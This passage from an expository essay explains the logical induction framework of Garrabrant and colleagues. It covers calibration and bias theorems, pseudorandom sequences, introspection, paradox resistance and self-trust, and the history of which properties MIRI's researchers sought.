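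A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing very little. Foster and Vohra give the example of outcomes that alternate between 0 and 1. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, while someone who forecasts 0.1 before each 0 and 0.9 before each 1 is not, although her forecasts are far more informative. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. This score is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster sorts events into groups with similar outcomes. In this example, the constant forecast scores 0.25, all from poor refinement, and the alternating forecast scores 0.01, all from poor calibration.

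Garrabrant and colleagues want a property that rules out any bias that an efficient method could detect. They define a divergent weighting as a sequence of weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. Weights of 0 and 1 pick out a subsequence, and fractions include a sentence partially. Let pᵢ be the price of the ith sentence on day i, and let tᵢ be 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The bias up to day n is

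[w₁(p₁ − t₁) + … + wₙ(pₙ − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

A negative bias means the prices were too low on average. The weighting is "generable from the market" if an efficient program can write, for each day, a formula that determines the weight from the prices so far. Traders use the same kind of formula to set the size of their orders.

Recurring unbiasedness is the theorem that, for every such weighting, the bias has 0 as a limit point, so if the bias converges, it converges to 0. Recurring calibration follows from choosing weights concentrated on a range of prices, as in the 80-cent example. The theorem also rules out the reasoner who hides what she knows. If an efficient rule can pick out the sentences she knows are true, and she keeps pricing them at 80 cents, a weighting that selects only those sentences has a bias of −20 cents.

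Checking calibration on a few fixed subsequences would not be enough. Foster and Vohra consider outcomes that repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1. A constant forecast of 0.5 matches the frequency over the whole sequence, over the odd-numbered days and over the even-numbered days, but not over every fourth day, when the outcome is always the same. A logical inductor has to be calibrated on the subsequences picked by all efficient rules at once, including rules that use its own prices.

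### The trader who profits from a bias

To prove recurring unbiasedness, suppose that every day has a weight of 1 and that the bias stays below −10 cents from some early day onwards. Starting on day 99, a trader buys 1/2,000 of a share in each day's sentence for 2,000 days, for a total of one share.

We can see that he profits by comparing him with someone who bought a full share every day from the start. By day 2,098, her shares would be worth at least $209.80 more than she paid. At most $98 of that gain could come from the 98 days he missed, so full shares bought on his 2,000 days would have gained at least $111.80. The fractions he bought therefore gain more than 5 cents. He can begin another round later, buying smaller fractions for longer, and gain at least 5 cents again. A general lemma combines the rounds into a single trader with limited losses and unlimited gains.

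This trader relies on the bias persisting. After the fourth cluster in the table, the reasoner's prices have been about 49 cents too low on average, but anyone who buys in response will lose money on the next 10,000 sentences. The proof therefore shows only that the bias can't stay below zero by a fixed margin forever. A similar argument, with a trader who sells shares, shows that it can't stay above zero by a fixed margin forever either. Since each new sentence moves the average less and less, the bias can't keep crossing zero without passing close to it, so zero is a limit point.

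### A stronger guarantee with feedback

The guarantee is stronger if traders can find out each result before they have to bet again. Garrabrant and colleagues formalize this with a deferral function f, which maps each number n to a later day f(n) and can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). They consider weightings that count only the sentences numbered f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. If a program can determine whether sentence f(n) is true in time proportional to f(n + 1), then the bias on these sentences converges to 0. They call this unbiasedness from feedback.

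The selected sentences may have to be very far apart. If checking the nth sentence takes 2ⁿ steps, a suitable choice starts with sentences 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, where each number after the first is the number of steps it takes to check the previous selected sentence. The next number has 19,729 digits.

The trader in this proof begins with $1. On each selected day he spends at most a small fixed fraction ε of his wealth on that day's sentence, and he sells on the next selected day. By then an efficient program can work out whether the sentence is true, so the market's price must be close to $1 or $0. Because his bets are proportional to his wealth, his gains and losses multiply, and he can never lose more than the dollar he started with. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the logarithm of his wealth is at least

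ε × (total weight so far) × (−bias − 2ε) − a constant.

If the bias drops below −3ε infinitely often, this is at least ε² times the total weight, minus the constant, on each of those occasions, and so has no upper limit. This holds even if the bias doesn't persist and the trader can't predict when it will appear, so the theorem can guarantee convergence rather than only a limit point.

### Sequences that look random

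The theorems on bias constrain averages, and they leave open what price any particular sentence should have. For sequences that look random, Garrabrant and colleagues prove something more definite. They call a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to the market, if for every divergent weighting generable from that market

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) converges to p.

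In other words, no efficient rule can pick out a part of the sequence where true sentences are more common or less common than in the rest, even if it uses the reasoner's prices. If an efficiently computable sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p.

For example, let the nth sentence be "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7". If these sentences are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, a logical inductor learns to price each at about 10 cents by day n. The price eventually moves to $1 or $0, but only after the deductive process settles the digit. We have to assume the sentences are pseudorandom, since nobody has proved even that one in ten digits of π is a 7.

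The trader in the proof buys shares when the price is more than a small margin ε below p. He never has more than one share in total waiting for a result. To keep track, he uses a quick routine that may be slow to notice that the process has settled a sentence, but never reports a result too early. On average a fraction p of his shares pay, while he spends at most p − ε/2 on each. After allowing $1 for the share still waiting, his net worth in every plausible world is eventually at least

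(ε/4) × (number of shares bought so far) − 1,

which grows without limit.

This proof shows why the definition refers to the market's own prices. The trader looks at the prices to decide how much to buy, so the amounts he buys are themselves a weighting generable from the market, and the definition ensures that a fraction p of those shares will pay out. If a sequence looked random only to programs that ignored the prices, the sentences he bought might be true less often than the rest.

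The reference to prices also allows for a reasoner who knows more than any efficient program. The market may take much longer than polynomial time to compute, so it could find a pattern in the digits that the traders can't find by themselves. If it priced the true sentences at 90 cents and most of the false ones at 5 cents, a weighting that favoured high prices would select mostly true sentences. The sequence would not be pseudorandom relative to that market, so the theorem would not require the reasoner to return to 10%.

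In the special case where every sentence in the sequence is provable, the frequency of truth is 1 under every weighting, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must converge to $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove their theorem on timely belief in provable sentences. At the other extreme, if independent tosses of a biased coin decided which sentences were true, the sequence would almost surely be pseudorandom, with frequency equal to the coin's probability of heads.

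### Clusters and first digits

The frequency of truth in the clusters never converges, so they aren't pseudorandom under this definition. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a more general version of the theorem, which considers only "patient" weightings. Given a deferral function f, a weighting is patient if the total weight it places on the days from n to f(n) has a fixed limit that holds for every n.

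If f(n) is at least 11n, for instance, then f(n) always falls after the end of the cluster that contains the nth sentence. A patient weighting can then give each cluster only a limited total weight, however many sentences it contains. Each cluster counts at most as much as a few coin tosses, so the swings in the table disappear from the weighted average. If the digits of π are unpredictable, this average converges to 50% for every patient weighting. The theorem then implies that the price of the nth cluster sentence on day n converges to 50 cents, which is the right probability, even though the reasoner's record continues to look terrible.

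The theorem requires only that some suitable f exists. If f grows faster, fewer weightings are patient, so more sequences can count as pseudorandom. In the proof, the trader treats a share as outstanding until its sentence is settled and day f(n) has passed, so the trader's purchases form a patient weighting.

The general version also allows the right probability to change from day to day, or with the market's prices. Suppose the odd-numbered sentences claim that a late digit of π is a 7, and the even-numbered ones claim that a late digit is even. If nothing predicts the digits better than chance, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the odd-numbered sentences and about 50% to the even-numbered ones.

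These theorems recover the Benford test. If the sentences "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" are pseudorandom with frequency log₁₀2, their prices converge to about 30.1 cents. The match with the earlier generalised test is not exact, because that test limited how far the frequency could stray after a given number of sentences, whereas the 2016 definition only requires the frequency to converge. The earlier test also covered only selections made by fast programs, while the 2016 definition adds selections based on prices. The patient weightings serve the same purpose as the independent subsequences in the 2016 paper on delays, but this theorem applies to fixed mathematical facts as well as genuinely random outcomes.

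### What forecasters could already do

Statisticians had studied calibration for decades before 2016, mostly with the weather as their example. Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability is certain that she will be calibrated. For any infinite test set of days, she assigns probability 1 to her average forecast matching the frequency of rain, as long as she decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather.

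Dawid considered this result destructive for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that she thinks tomorrow's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, but 80% of the maximums so far have exceeded the temperatures she named. Coherence still requires her to be certain that her future forecasts will be calibrated, and she is incoherent if she adjusts them to correct for her record. A logical inductor can make such corrections because its prices need to be coherent only in the limit. The theorems about its bias also describe its actual prices and don't depend on the probabilities it assigns to statements about itself.

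Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no coherent forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence. In his proof, the probability of rain depends on the forecast. Whenever the forecaster announces a probability a, it rains with some different probability f(a). The frequency of rain on those days then converges to f(a), so she is miscalibrated for every a she announces.

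Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, got round this by letting the forecaster choose her forecasts partly at random, so that nature cannot predict them exactly. Their later survey gives a short proof. If the forecaster knew the probabilities with which nature chose the weather, she could announce the chance of rain each day, rounded to the nearest 1/k, and expect a score of at most about 1/k. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy nature might use. By the minimax theorem for two-player games, some single randomised strategy does equally well against all of them.

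According to the survey, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra later extended this result, showing that a randomised forecaster can pass every calibration test on a countable list, which could include all the tests a computer can carry out. The forecaster can do this on any sequence, with no knowledge of meteorology. So calibration against all efficient tests was not new in itself, and it is poor evidence that a forecaster understands her subject.

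Continuous tests were an alternative to randomisation. *Predictions as statements and decisions* explains that Oakes's and Dawid's examples defeat tests with sharp boundaries between forecasts, but tests with continuous boundaries work even if they are arbitrarily close to sharp ones. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) traces calibration through continuous tests to Kakade and Foster's deterministic method and to defensive forecasting. The logical induction theorems take the same approach by using gradual weights.

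These classical results did not cover delays in learning outcomes. Dawid's forecaster and Foster and Vohra's both learn each outcome the next day, and *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) calls the assumption that the forecaster observes every outcome "crucial". *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that its predictor is calibrated, in a weighted sense, on every sequence, but that predictor also sees each outcome before its next forecast. In logic, there may be no limit on the delay. The corresponding convergence theorem for logical inductors requires feedback, and without it the bias is only guaranteed to return to zero from time to time.

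A weather forecaster predicts a single sequence of days, whereas a logical inductor prices sentences that each belong to many sequences. For example, "Program A outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to the sequence about whether A outputs 17 on each input, and to the sequence about which number A outputs on input 32. A logical inductor's prices have to be unbiased, in the recurring sense, on every efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, while also becoming coherent with one another.

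In the classical setting, researchers can also prove how quickly the calibration error shrinks, and they are still improving the rates. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) is one example, and the T in its title is the number of forecasts. The theorems for logical inductors don't include a rate.

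## Self-knowledge and self-trust

A logical inductor assigns prices to sentences about programs, and the market is itself a program. "The price of φ on day 100 is above 70 cents" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, which the market also prices. Introspection and self-trust, two of the seventeen desiderata, concern such sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the wish for self-trust to David Hilbert in 1902, when mathematicians hoped to use logic to justify its own methods. Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb later proved that a consistent theory can do this only to a very limited extent.

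### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Let T be a theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write □φ for the sentence of arithmetic "T proves φ". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), if T is consistent, T does not prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem (1955), if T proves "□φ implies φ", then T proves φ. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in three steps.

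1. Suppose T proves "□φ implies φ". If we add not-φ to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves that □φ is false, in other words that T does not prove φ.
2. To say that T does not prove φ is to say that T together with not-φ is consistent. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

A reasoner would naturally express trust in her own proofs as "□φ implies φ". If she believes exactly what T proves, then by Löb's theorem she can accept this only for sentences that T proves anyway. She could not say of a conjecture that T leaves undecided, "if I ever prove this, it will be true". Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is a contradiction, since "T does not prove a contradiction" means that T is consistent. Human mathematicians do trust their future proofs, and Garrabrant and colleagues take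 this as a reason to look for a weaker kind of trust that a reasoner could have.

### What an inductor believes about consistency

Any computable function f defines a sequence whose nth sentence is "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, every one of these sentences is true, and each is a theorem because a finite search would confirm it. The sequence is also efficiently computable, because a program only has to write down a definition of f and the number n, without calculating f(n). The price that a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic gives the nth sentence on day n therefore converges to $1. If f(n) is Ack(n, n), the inductor becomes nearly certain that searches far too long for anyone to carry out would find no contradiction.

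This is less of an escape from Gödel's theorem than it may sound, because Peano arithmetic also proves each of these sentences, one at a time. The inductor's advantage is that it believes them long before it could check them. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that even this is unimpressive by itself, since a program that assumed every theory to be consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well. But that program would be wrong about an inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction. For any efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" converges to $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. An inductor can also learn to trust theories stronger than its own. For any computable length, an inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to believe that the standard axioms of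 set theory yield no contradiction within that length, if those axioms are consistent.

Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it neither proves nor refutes the unrestricted sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent". By the non-dogmatism theorem, the limiting price of a sentence is below $1 unless the theory proves it, and above $0 unless the theory refutes it. A market that priced "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" at 0 every day would be giving away shares. If the price only approached 0, a trader could buy one share when it fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. He would spend less than $1 in total on an unlimited number of shares, and so exploit the market. The price of inconsistency therefore has a limit above 0, and the price of consistency has a limit below $1. The theorem does not determine how far below $1 that limit is, and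 it need not even be high.

The reasoner is nearly certain that there is no contradiction within any length she can specify, yet she never becomes certain that there is none at all. These beliefs are compatible because a world can satisfy every axiom of Peano arithmetic and still contain "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. In such a world there may be a "proof" of a contradiction whose length is a non-standard number. The deductive process never produces evidence against these worlds.

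The same pattern appears with the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. If all the programs in an efficiently computable sequence halt, the price of "the nth program halts" converges to $1. If none of them halts, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" converges to $0 for every computable f. But if Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a particular program runs forever, the price of "this program halts" stays above $0 in the limit. A program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic is one example.

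### Knowing her own prices

Trusting Peano arithmetic is not yet trusting oneself. The introspection theorem concerns the reasoner's beliefs about her own current prices. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, and let ψₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 80 cents". Choose any efficiently computable sequence of margins δₙ that shrinks to 0. The theorem says that there are error terms εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

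- if the price of φₙ is between 60 and 80 cents and more than δₙ from either end, the price of ψₙ is above 1 − εₙ;
- if the price of φₙ is outside that range by at least δₙ, the price of ψₙ is below εₙ.

With a margin of one cent on day 100, the first condition covers prices between 61 and 79 cents, and the second covers prices of 59 cents or less and 81 cents or more. The theorem gives no guarantee for prices between these ranges. The bounds of 60 and 80 cents are an example, and the bounds may change from day to day.

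The trader that enforces the first condition reads the price of φₙ and buys ψₙ if that price is comfortably inside the range and ψₙ is cheap. It can do this without running the market's program. The deductive process later works through the market's calculation for day n, which confirms ψₙ.

The regress that made Hintikka's principle look doubtful is not a problem here. The sentences ψ₁, ψ₂, … also form an efficiently computable sequence, so the theorem applies to the inductor's beliefs about their prices. It can be repeated for any fixed number of levels, though each further level may take longer to learn.

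### A sentence about its own price

Self-knowledge often leads to paradox. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Such sentences were an obstacle to setting prices at all, but requiring the traders' orders to be continuous removed it. By the paradox resistance theorem, the price of χₙ on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows, and the same result holds for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 dollar.

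To see why, consider a trader who on day 100 buys one share if the price is 79 cents or less, none at 80 cents, and a proportionate fraction in between. Above 80 cents, he sells in the same way, up to one share at 81 cents.

| Price of χ₁₀₀ | χ₁₀₀ is | His order | His gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70¢ | True | Buys 1 share | 30¢ |
| 79.5¢ | True | Buys 0.5 | 10.25¢ |
| 79.9¢ | True | Buys 0.1 | 2.01¢ |
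| 80¢ | False | Nothing | 0 |
| 80.1¢ | False | Sells 0.1 | 8.01¢ |
| 90¢ | False | Sells 1 | 90¢ |

The trader gains at every price except 80 cents. He limits how many shares he has outstanding because he has to wait for the deductive process to confirm each result. Even so, he would exploit the market if the price stayed at least a fixed distance from 80 cents on infinitely many days. Other traders can switch from buying to selling over a much narrower price range. A trader whose order grows from zero to a full share within 2⁻ⁿ dollars of 80 cents forces the price to be that close on all but finitely many days.

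The price can't be exactly 80 cents every day, however, because every χₙ would then be false, and a trader could make 80 cents on each by selling one share. By the theorem on recurring unbiasedness, the frequency of true sentences must keep returning to 80%. If it is about 80% after 1,000 sentences, then about 800 of them were priced just below 80 cents and about 200 at or just above it. Buying one share of each would have cost about $800 and paid out about $800.

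This example also explains the gaps in the introspection theorem. Suppose the price of χₙ is just below 80 cents. If the reasoner were nearly certain of this, she would also be nearly certain of χₙ, because the two claims are equivalent. The price would then be near $1, so she can be only about 80% confident that it is below 80 cents. A stronger proof could not close the gaps, because a reasoner who always knew which side of a threshold her price was on would contradict herself.

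Garrabrant and colleagues attribute the inductor's success with paradoxes of self-reference to continuity. They suspect, but have not proved, that other reasoners with limited computing time could use the same method. The example does show that some imprecision is unavoidable.

### Expected values of logical quantities

To describe beliefs about later prices, we need the reasoner's expected value for a quantity that is already fixed but that she has not calculated. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula X that, according to the theory, exactly one number satisfies. The examples that matter here lie between 0 and 1. One is the number that equals 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise. Another is the price of φ on day 1,000,000. The reasoner's expected value of X on day n is

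Eₙ(X) = [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")] / n.

On day 4, for example, if the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are 100, 80, 50 and 10 cents, the expected value is 2.4/4, or 0.6.

The more familiar method is to divide the range into intervals, multiply each interval's value by its probability, and add the results. This can give an impossible answer before the reasoner has learned that X has only one value. If the reasoner gave a probability of 90% both to X lying between 1/2 and 3/4 and to X lying between 3/4 and 1, counting each interval at its lower end would give an expected value of at least 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.125, even though X cannot exceed 1. An average of prices avoids this problem because it always stays between 0 and 1.

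These expected values behave much as they do in ordinary probability theory. For a fixed X they converge over time, and the expected value of a sum approaches the sum of the expected values. If 1(φₙ) equals 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, then Eₙ(1(φₙ)) approaches the price of φₙ.

### No expected net update

In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner's current probability is a weighted average of the probabilities she might have later. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of finding evidence that would raise her probability of someone's guilt to 90%, and that otherwise it will be 20%, her probability now must be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. A similar rule holds for a logical inductor, even though its probabilities also change as it computes for longer, without any new evidence from the world.

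Let f be a deferral function, and let Lₙ be the price that φₙ will have on the later day f(n). For every efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Lₙ),

where ≈ means that the difference converges to 0. If the reasoner can tell that she is going to price these sentences at 70 cents, she learns to price them at about 70 cents already.

The proof relies on introspection. On day f(n), the inductor can estimate its own current price for φₙ almost exactly, so a ticket that pays that price, Lₙ dollars, will cost nearly the same as a share of φₙ. Suppose that on day n the share costs 40 cents and the ticket 55. A trader can buy the share, sell the ticket and reverse both trades on day f(n), when the two prices are nearly equal. The trader makes about 15 cents without knowing anything about φₙ.

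This theorem does not show that a reasoner trusts her future beliefs, as Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate with a reasoner who expects to go mad. She is sure she will work out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite, assigning φ a probability of 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. If her current probability for φ is 50%, the expected value of her later probability is also 50%. She expects no net change in her probability, yet she has no confidence in her later beliefs.

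### The self-trust theorem

A first attempt at something stronger is

Pₙ(φₙ, given that Lₙ > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to 0". In words, if the reasoner learned that she was going to give φₙ a probability above p, she would now give it at least about p. The deluded reasoner fails this test, because for her, a high later price means that φ is false.

A logical inductor doesn't satisfy this version either, and shouldn't. Let φₙ be the paradoxical sentence "Lₙ is below 50 cents", where Lₙ is the later price. Given that Lₙ is above 50 cents, φₙ is false, so its probability ought to be 0. Someone who knows her later price exactly can outperform her later self on this sentence, because her later self can't settle which side of 50 cents the price is on.

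The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "Lₙ > p" with a continuous indicator. Let Iₙ be 0 if Lₙ is at or below p, 1 if it is above p + δₙ, and (Lₙ − p)/δₙ in between, where the δₙ form an efficiently computable sequence of positive numbers. The self-trust theorem says that

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Iₙ) ≳ p × Eₙ(Iₙ).

The threshold p may also change from day to day. Dividing both sides of the inequality by Eₙ(Iₙ) gives roughly the first version, except that the reasoner sees the later price slightly imprecisely. On the paradoxical sentence with p at 50 cents, the later price will be so close to the threshold that Iₙ is almost 0. Both sides are then close to 0, so the inequality imposes no real constraint. If the reasoner learns only that her later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, she gives φₙ a probability of about 50%.

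For an ordinary sentence, the inequality constrains what the reasoner can believe. Suppose φₙ costs 25 cents today, and she thinks it has a 20% chance of costing 95 cents on day f(n) and will otherwise cost 7.5 cents. This fits the rule about net updates, since 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.25. With p at 90 cents and a small δₙ, Eₙ(Iₙ) is 0.2. The theorem then requires her to value "φₙ is true and its later price is high" at 18 cents or more, apart from the error. Given a high later price, she must therefore be at least 90% confident in a sentence she now thinks is 25% likely. The reasoner who expects to go mad would violate the inequality, with 0 on the left side and 0.45 on the right.

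The proof generalises the argument about net updates. That argument still works if we multiply both the share and the ticket by any weight that depends continuously on the prices on day f(n), because by then the weight is just a known number. Taking Iₙ as the weight gives

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Iₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Lₙ × Iₙ).

Whenever Iₙ is above 0, Lₙ is above p, so the right side is at least about p × Eₙ(Iₙ). A sharp condition would not work as a weight because a trader's orders cannot jump at a threshold.

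### How much trust this is

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to a reasoner endorsing all its future proofs at once. The self-trust theorem is about probabilities instead of proofs, applies to one specified later day at a time, and allows for errors. It doesn't state how fast these errors shrink, so a logical inductor can distrust itself completely for the first million days.

The errors also matter more when the later belief is unlikely. In the example above, an error of one cent would reduce the guarantee from 90% to 85%, because 0.17 divided by 0.2 is 0.85. But if she thought the chance of a high later price was only 1%, the same error would cancel the guarantee. The theorem therefore does little to constrain how she would respond to a change of mind that she considers very improbable.

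A program must be able to compute both the sequence of sentences and the sequence of later days, but the later self may be a far more powerful reasoner. For example, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* uses the prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) to turn an ordinary inductor into one that withstands exponential-time traders. Since 2^(2ⁿ) is a permissible deferral function, the reasoner can defer on day n to its prices on day 2^(2ⁿ). For day 5, that is day 4,294,967,296, though the theorem guarantees deferral only in the limit and not on any particular day.

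The self-trust theorem does not extend to other reasoners, even good ones, because it depends on a trader being able to buy today and sell later in the same market. Suppose two inductors over Peano arithmetic have prices for the same undecidable sentence that converge to 60 and 90 cents. The first can learn to predict that the second's price will be above 80 cents on any given late day, but its own price stays near 60. The sentence will never be proved or disproved, so no trader can profit from the disagreement.

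It also does not cover the reasoner's final opinion, which is the limit her price approaches and may not be computable. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether an inductor over Peano arithmetic could meet two conditions: Peano arithmetic proves that the inductor's price for each sentence has a limit, and the current price for each sentence approaches the inductor's expected value for that limit.

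The first property is easy to arrange by adding an instruction to set all prices to 0 forever if a contradiction ever appears in the deductive process. The instruction never takes effect if Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it lets Peano arithmetic prove that the limits exist in either case. The second property then fails because the reasoner cannot rule out inconsistency. Her price for a trivial truth such as "1=1 or not 1=1" converges to $1. But she believes that the limit is $1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and $0 if it isn't, so her expected value for the limit approaches her probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If that probability settles at 90%, she eventually prices the tautology at almost $1 while expecting a limit of about 90 cents on average.

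Garrabrant suggested starting from a deductive process that accepts a sentence only if it is consistent with everything accepted so far, in the spirit of Demski's prior. A commenter tried a construction of this kind, then noted that one step was false and that the construction was probably broken. The same commenter sketched a proof that assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent makes no difference, in the long run, to an inductor's expectation of its own price on any computable later day. If the sketch is correct, the inductor's uncertainty about consistency interferes only with its trust in its limiting prices.

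## Which properties were sought and which were not

Ten of the seventeen desiderata follow from the logical induction criterion as theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues write that they designed their algorithm to meet only two others, computable approximability and approximate inexploitability. Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* gives a different account. He spent roughly ten months looking for an algorithm that would both pass the Benford test and converge to a coherent limit, and thought of the gambler only at the end.

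The accounts are compatible, because the paper sets out the logic of the result and the *History* describes the research. The proofs assume inexploitability and derive coherence and good statistics from it. Garrabrant already wanted coherence and good statistics, and he became interested in inexploitability because it seemed to imply both. He and Taylor confirmed that it did on the day of the discovery. Someone who read only the paper could easily mistake coherence and good statistics for by-products.

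Other properties are more plausibly by-products. As Garrabrant recalls, the first market that met both goals already had "basically all the properties" in the final paper, so nobody had to add a component to get self-trust or sensible conditional probabilities. But he doesn't say when the team proved each theorem, so it is unclear how many of these properties anyone had noticed in February 2016.

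### Three groups of properties

| Group | Properties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit goals before February 2016 | Coherence in the limit; right frequencies for sentences that look random | Garrabrant dates the joint goal to about May 2015, and the Benford paper of October 2015 ends with the same problem |
| Stronger forms of these goals | Timely belief in theorems; affine coherence; calibration and lack of bias | Inductive coherence, a subgoal from July 2015, already requires the first and a special case of the second; the theorems on bias extend the statistical goal to sequences that don't look random |
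| Absent from the recorded goals of this search | Introspection and self-trust; non-dogmatism and its stronger forms; domination of the universal semimeasure; closure under conditioning | Garrabrant's *History* names none of them as a target, and MIRI's two posts from 2016 name only the two goals in the first row |

The evidence for the first row is the strongest because part of it predates the discovery. Later documents are consistent with it. In MIRI's *New paper* (September 2016), which announced the result, Soares lists nine properties of logical inductors but traces the work to Garrabrant's attempts to achieve just two things at once.

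The line between the first two rows is less clear. In Garrabrant's *History*, the logical goal is coherence in the limit. In April 2016, MIRI described it more ambitiously, as noticing patterns in what is provable before proving the individual claims. For example, even before a reasoner can run a program, she should see that it cannot output both an odd and an even number, so her probabilities for odd and even output should sum to at most 1. By that description, timely belief in theorems was nearly a goal in its own right.

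Affine coherence goes well beyond the goal of inductive coherence, which covers three sequences of sentences when exactly one sentence in each triple is true. Affine coherence covers any linear equation or inequality between truth values, as long as an efficient program can write it down and its coefficients stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of seven sequences in which exactly three of every seven sentences are true, but it is hard to tell which three. A logical inductor learns to price each new set of seven so that the prices add up to about $3. If it then finds that one of the sentences is false, the price of that sentence falls to 0 and the others have to rise.

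No document lists calibration as a separate goal, so its place in the second row is a matter of judgment. The best reason for putting it there is that MIRI explained the statistical goal in April by saying that a reasoner who can't evaluate a claim should give it a probability of 90% if 90% of similar claims have been true.

The third row shows only what this particular search left out. Most of its entries match items on the list of seventeen desiderata, which others had proposed over many decades. Rudolf Carnap had asked for something like non-dogmatism by 1962, and I. J. Good had discussed conditional probabilities for limited reasoners in 1950. The researchers may also have had one entry more in mind than the *History* suggests. MIRI notes that Garrabrant first developed the 2016 results as a response to Ray Solomonoff, whose 1964 theory of prediction is the source of the universal semimeasure.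 But Garrabrant could have wanted to do something Solomonoff's theory could not without also wanting to match what it could do.

### Whether anyone was looking for self-trust

Self-trust seems to be a property that the field had long wanted but that this search did not aim at. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, gives some evidence about what MIRI wanted. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers, including one about a theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs. Soares replied that MIRI was actively working on methods of probabilistic reasoning that avoid the standard paradoxes of self-reference, and he cited logical induction as a recent success. He wrote this seven months after the discovery, so he may have been describing the aim with hindsight.

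The two efforts also share mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute the inductor's success with paradoxes to the continuity of the traders' bets, which came from MIRI's earlier work on self-reference, the problem that self-trust belongs to. Garrabrant wasn't aiming at self-trust, but it was hardly an accident that his solution included it, because he borrowed its key device from colleagues working on that problem.

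There is no good reason to call the self-trust result a surprise. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had argued that problems with reflection probably don't arise for probabilistic reasoners who judge their own reliability as humans do. Soares agreed, and pointed out that people mostly manage to trust themselves. Both expected a good probabilistic theory to avoid the difficulties of formal proof.

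The researchers say they were surprised by how difficult it was to combine the two goals. Soares writes in the announcement, and again in his comments to Open Philanthropy, that the simple algorithms for the two goals seemed incompatible. In the paper's discussion section, Garrabrant and colleagues call it "perhaps remarkable" that their algorithm can develop accurate beliefs about arithmetic without learning what the sentences mean. They could number all the basic sentences of arithmetic and report proofs to the algorithm only in the form "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", and its beliefs would still become accurate. That remark is about the method as a whole. In these remarks, the researchers don't express surprise at any theorem in the third row.

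### Doubt about unproved sentences

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice to assign probability 0 or 1 only to what is logically false or true. The advice matters in Bayesian statistics because conditioning on evidence can never move a probability away from 0 or 1. In mathematics, the obvious version of the rule would forbid both values for any sentence without a proof or a refutation.

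Logical inductors violate non-dogmatism if it means that an undecided sentence must never be priced at $0 or $1 on any day. Each day, the Garrabrant inductor prices only finitely many sentences and gives all the others 0, including undecided ones. The non-dogmatism theorem guarantees only that the price of an undecided sentence stays away from $0 and $1 in the limit.

The proof uses the trader described earlier in the discussion of Peano arithmetic's consistency, who buys one share below 50 cents, another below 25, and so on. He eventually stops buying if the price converges to any limit above 0. For example, if the price falls steadily towards 1 cent, he buys his sixth share when it drops below 1.5625 cents and never buys a seventh. He then gains a little over $5 in worlds where φ is true, which the criterion permits because the gain is finite.

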